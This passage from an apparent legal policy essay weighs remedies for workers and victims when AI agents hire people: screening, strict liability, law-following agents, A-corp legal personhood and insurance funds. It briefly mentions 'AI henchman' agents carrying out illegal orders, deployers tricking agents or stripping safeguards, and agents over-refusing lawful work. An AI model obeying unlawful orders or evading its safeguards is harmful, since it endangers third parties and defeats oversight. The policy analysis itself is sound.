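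However, speed and repetition are signs of automation, not harm. The 400 address checks would look suspicious by this measure, although most are harmless. A rule that pauses repeated jobs about the same person or home would let the checks through.

Even that rule would delay some lawful work, such as delivering court papers to someone who is out for the first two attempts. If a reviewer earning $30 an hour spent ten minutes on each paused set of jobs, each review would cost $5.

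The loss of privacy is a more serious problem. To notice repeated jobs about the woman, the marketplace has to keep a searchable record of people its customers are interested in, most of whom have never used the site. That record would be very useful to a stalker or a thief. The marketplace could reduce the danger by storing coded versions of names and addresses and deleting them after about a month, but a customer could then avoid detection by spreading the jobs over a longer period.

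A customer could also use several accounts, which is one reason to combine screening with identity checks. A marketplace that verified its customers could compare all of one person's accounts. It still would not see jobs on other sites unless marketplaces shared data, which would make the privacy problem worse.

No law clearly imposes this duty yet. In the EU, legislators would have to draft it narrowly, because governments cannot require services that host users' posts to monitor everything.

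### Strict liability

Strict liability makes someone pay or face punishment without proof that they were careless or had a guilty mind. Krook would extend it to deployers and workers for risks that are common knowledge, and to developers for risks to society as a whole. He focuses mainly on crimes, but the case for strict liability is stronger when the result is compensation than when it is a criminal conviction.

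Krook's proposal for deployers borrows from an English law, the Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous species pay for harm it causes, even if the keeper was careful. A deployer could similarly be the "keeper" of its AI agent. The woman would then not have to prove that the debt-collection firm supervised its agent badly. California's AB 316 does much less, because it only stops the firm from blaming the agent's autonomy.

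Krook sees a weakness in his comparison. If the rule depends on knowing that a particular agent is dangerous, a deployer whose agent has never misbehaved could escape liability. Legislators could avoid this by making deployers pay for certain harms regardless of what they knew. That would be hard on a small business that chose a good agent and checked its work. But the business would have used the agent for its own benefit and could insure against the risk, unlike the person the agent hired someone to follow.

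Punishing a careful deployer as a criminal is harder to justify. Krook discusses a better approach from Australia, where courts can infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. If a firm let an agent hire hundreds of people without any review, a court could treat that decision as evidence of recklessness. The firm could not avoid liability by showing that each manager knew very little.

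Workers are the wrong people to hold strictly liable. Suppose one errand in a thousand is part of a scheme that causes $20,000 of harm, and the worker has to pay all of it. The worker would owe an average of $20 per errand, leaving $5 of a $25 fee. Being careful would not reduce the risk, because the errand looks the same whether or not it is part of a scheme.

Strict liability could also protect the deployer by discouraging workers from coming forward. The woman may need one of the people who watched her to say who hired him, and he is less likely to do so if that makes him liable. Krook himself notes that if nobody can find the deployer, the police will have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible.

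Krook would presumably reply that he limits the rule to risks that are common knowledge. But the ordinary law of negligence can already deal with a worker who should have recognised the danger. He also suggests a duty to take reasonable care when dealing with agents, for example when an agent asks a worker to accept a huge transfer of money. This duty is much fairer, as long as it depends on what the worker could see.

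In discussing developers, Krook compares a dangerous agent to chemicals that leak from a factory into a river. The comparison fits attacks on infrastructure better than it does a missing payment or a frightened debtor. He concedes that people still find ways around developers' safeguards after years of research, so even a developer that tried hard could not be sure of complying.

### Can agents refuse to break the law?

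In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing agents to obey the law even when their users tell them not to. Krook explains that this could support a legal duty for developers to build such agents, strict liability for people who deploy agents that are not law-following, and a duty for users not to use illegal agents.

Without such limits, an agent completely loyal to its user would become what O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman". *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on AI and agency law, uses the same term for an agent that carries out even illegal or harmful orders. A human assistant might refuse such orders out of conscience or fear of prison, but developers have to build refusal into an AI agent.

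This proposal is the most promising answer to crimes split into small tasks for different workers, because the agent, unlike the workers, usually knows the whole plan. The agent might also refuse to help a deployer whom nobody could identify.

The law can be difficult to apply, though. Photographing someone in the street may be legal, while following them for a week may be harassment, and the threshold differs between countries. An agent that avoided every doubtful case would refuse lawful investigations and some journalism. It could instead stop and ask the deployer or a lawyer when a plan might be illegal, though that would not help if the deployer wanted to break the law.

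A determined deployer could also trick the agent, or run a freely available model after removing its safeguards. Agents make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. An explicit ban worked best in the experiments on cheating, which suggests that developers should give models specific rules. Developers already train many models to refuse some illegal requests, but no country appears to have adopted the full set of duties that Krook describes.

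### Should an AI agent be a legal person?

Companies are legal persons, so legislators could in principle give AI agents a similar status. Krook rejects the idea mainly because software is hard to punish when a user can start another copy. *Agents Aren't Agents* instead favours making the company that provides the agent fully responsible.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, to address the problem of copies. Krook describes it as a legal entity that would group a user's agents, make contracts and spend money for the user. A registry would list the A-corp's public key, and the A-corp's agents would sign messages with the matching secret key. Arbel and colleagues expect each signature check to take a fraction of a second, so a marketplace could easily make one before accepting a job.

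A court could fine an A-corp or make it pay a worker, even if its agents had copied themselves many times. But the worker could collect only as much as the A-corp owned. Suppose a deployer put $100 into an A-corp that hired 400 people at $25 each. If the A-corp's owners had limited liability, like shareholders in an ordinary company, the workers could share at most $100 and could not claim the full $10,000 from the deployer. The Roman fund for enslaved traders had a similar limit.

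Legislators could solve the problem by requiring every A-corp to hold enough money or insurance to cover claims. But that requirement would then protect workers, rather than the A-corp's legal status, and legislators could impose it on deployers without creating a new kind of legal person.

Mukherjee and Chang offer an alternative that keeps the blame on humans. They would let courts examine an agent's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safeguards as evidence about the people who built and used it. If an agent predicted that its jobs would frighten the woman but had no safeguard to stop it from continuing, a court could ask who had left it without one. This would help victims prove a case, but it would not help them find a missing deployer or provide any money.

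### Insurance and deposits

Workers and victims also need a source of payment when the deployer disappears or goes bankrupt. Escrow already provides one for wages. KlawWorker takes the full price of a job when the client posts it, but RentAHuman holds no money for jobs from enterprise customers. Requiring those customers to pay a deposit would be an easy improvement.

A deposit does not help the worker if the agent wrongly rejects the work. KlawWorker releases the money when the AI agent approves, so an agent that causes a dispute by mistake may also decide its outcome. The address checker needs someone independent to look at the photograph.

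Injuries are harder to cover because compulsory liability insurance pays only if the deployer is liable. The worker with the broken ankle has a weak claim against the firm, so its insurer would probably pay nothing. Accident insurance that covers workers regardless of fault would be more useful. In the earlier example, injuries cost an average of $2 per errand. If one job in 100 goes unpaid, replacing the lost $25 fee adds an average of 25 cents per errand. A marketplace could cover both by charging $2.25 per errand, or about 9% of a $25 fee, plus administrative costs.

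Similar schemes exist elsewhere. American freight brokers must provide a $75,000 bond or trust fund, which can pay hauliers if a broker does not. In the UK, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers, with money that ultimately comes from insured motorists. The bureau is a particularly good model for cases where the deployer is anonymous, because victims can be compensated without finding the person responsible.

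Herbosch has suggested insurance schemes for harm caused by AI agents, and in 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance and a compensation fund for damage caused by robots. No government or marketplace seems to have created such a fund for workers hired by AI agents.

Honest clients would object to paying for other people's misconduct. The fund could charge new or badly behaved customers more, and sue any deployers it could find. It would also attract fraud, since someone could post a fake job, pretend to do it and claim that the client had vanished. Verified identities and a limit on early claims would reduce that risk.

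Insurance is least useful for crimes. Most liability policies exclude harm the customer intended, and if an innocent worker becomes a suspect, a fund could at most pay for a lawyer.

### How the proposals compare

The table assumes that each reform is introduced by itself:

| Reform | Worker is unpaid | Worker is injured | Someone uses the worker in a crime | Works against an anonymous deployer? |
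|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified client | Shows whom to pursue | Shows whom to sue, but does not prove fault | Helps police look beyond the worker | Yes, unless a front man registers |
| Disclosure to workers | Helps if it includes the client's name | Little help | May warn the worker and provides evidence | Only partly, because the deployer can lie |
| Screening across jobs | No | No | May stop the scheme | Yes, if the jobs can be linked |
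| Strict liability for deployers | Adds little, because the deployer already owes the money | Helps if the rule covers accidents at work | Helps the victim get compensation | No |
| Law-following agents | May prevent deliberate non-payment | Little help | May stop the scheme at the start | Yes, if the safeguards hold |
| Legal personhood | Pays only what the agent owns | Pays only what the agent owns, if it is liable | May allow a fine, but does not clear the worker | Partly, if the agent has money |
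| Deposit and no-fault insurance | Yes | Yes | Little help | Yes, if someone collects the money in advance |

Several of these reforms rely on marketplaces, but agents can hire without one. Luna recruited staff through job advertisements and telephone interviews. An agent with an email account and a payment card could write to a courier directly, and no marketplace would check the client, compare the jobs or collect a deposit. Payment companies could still verify who was paying, and a law-following agent could still refuse. A deployer could avoid both by using its own software and paying in cryptocurrency, though some workers might be more suspicious of such an offer.
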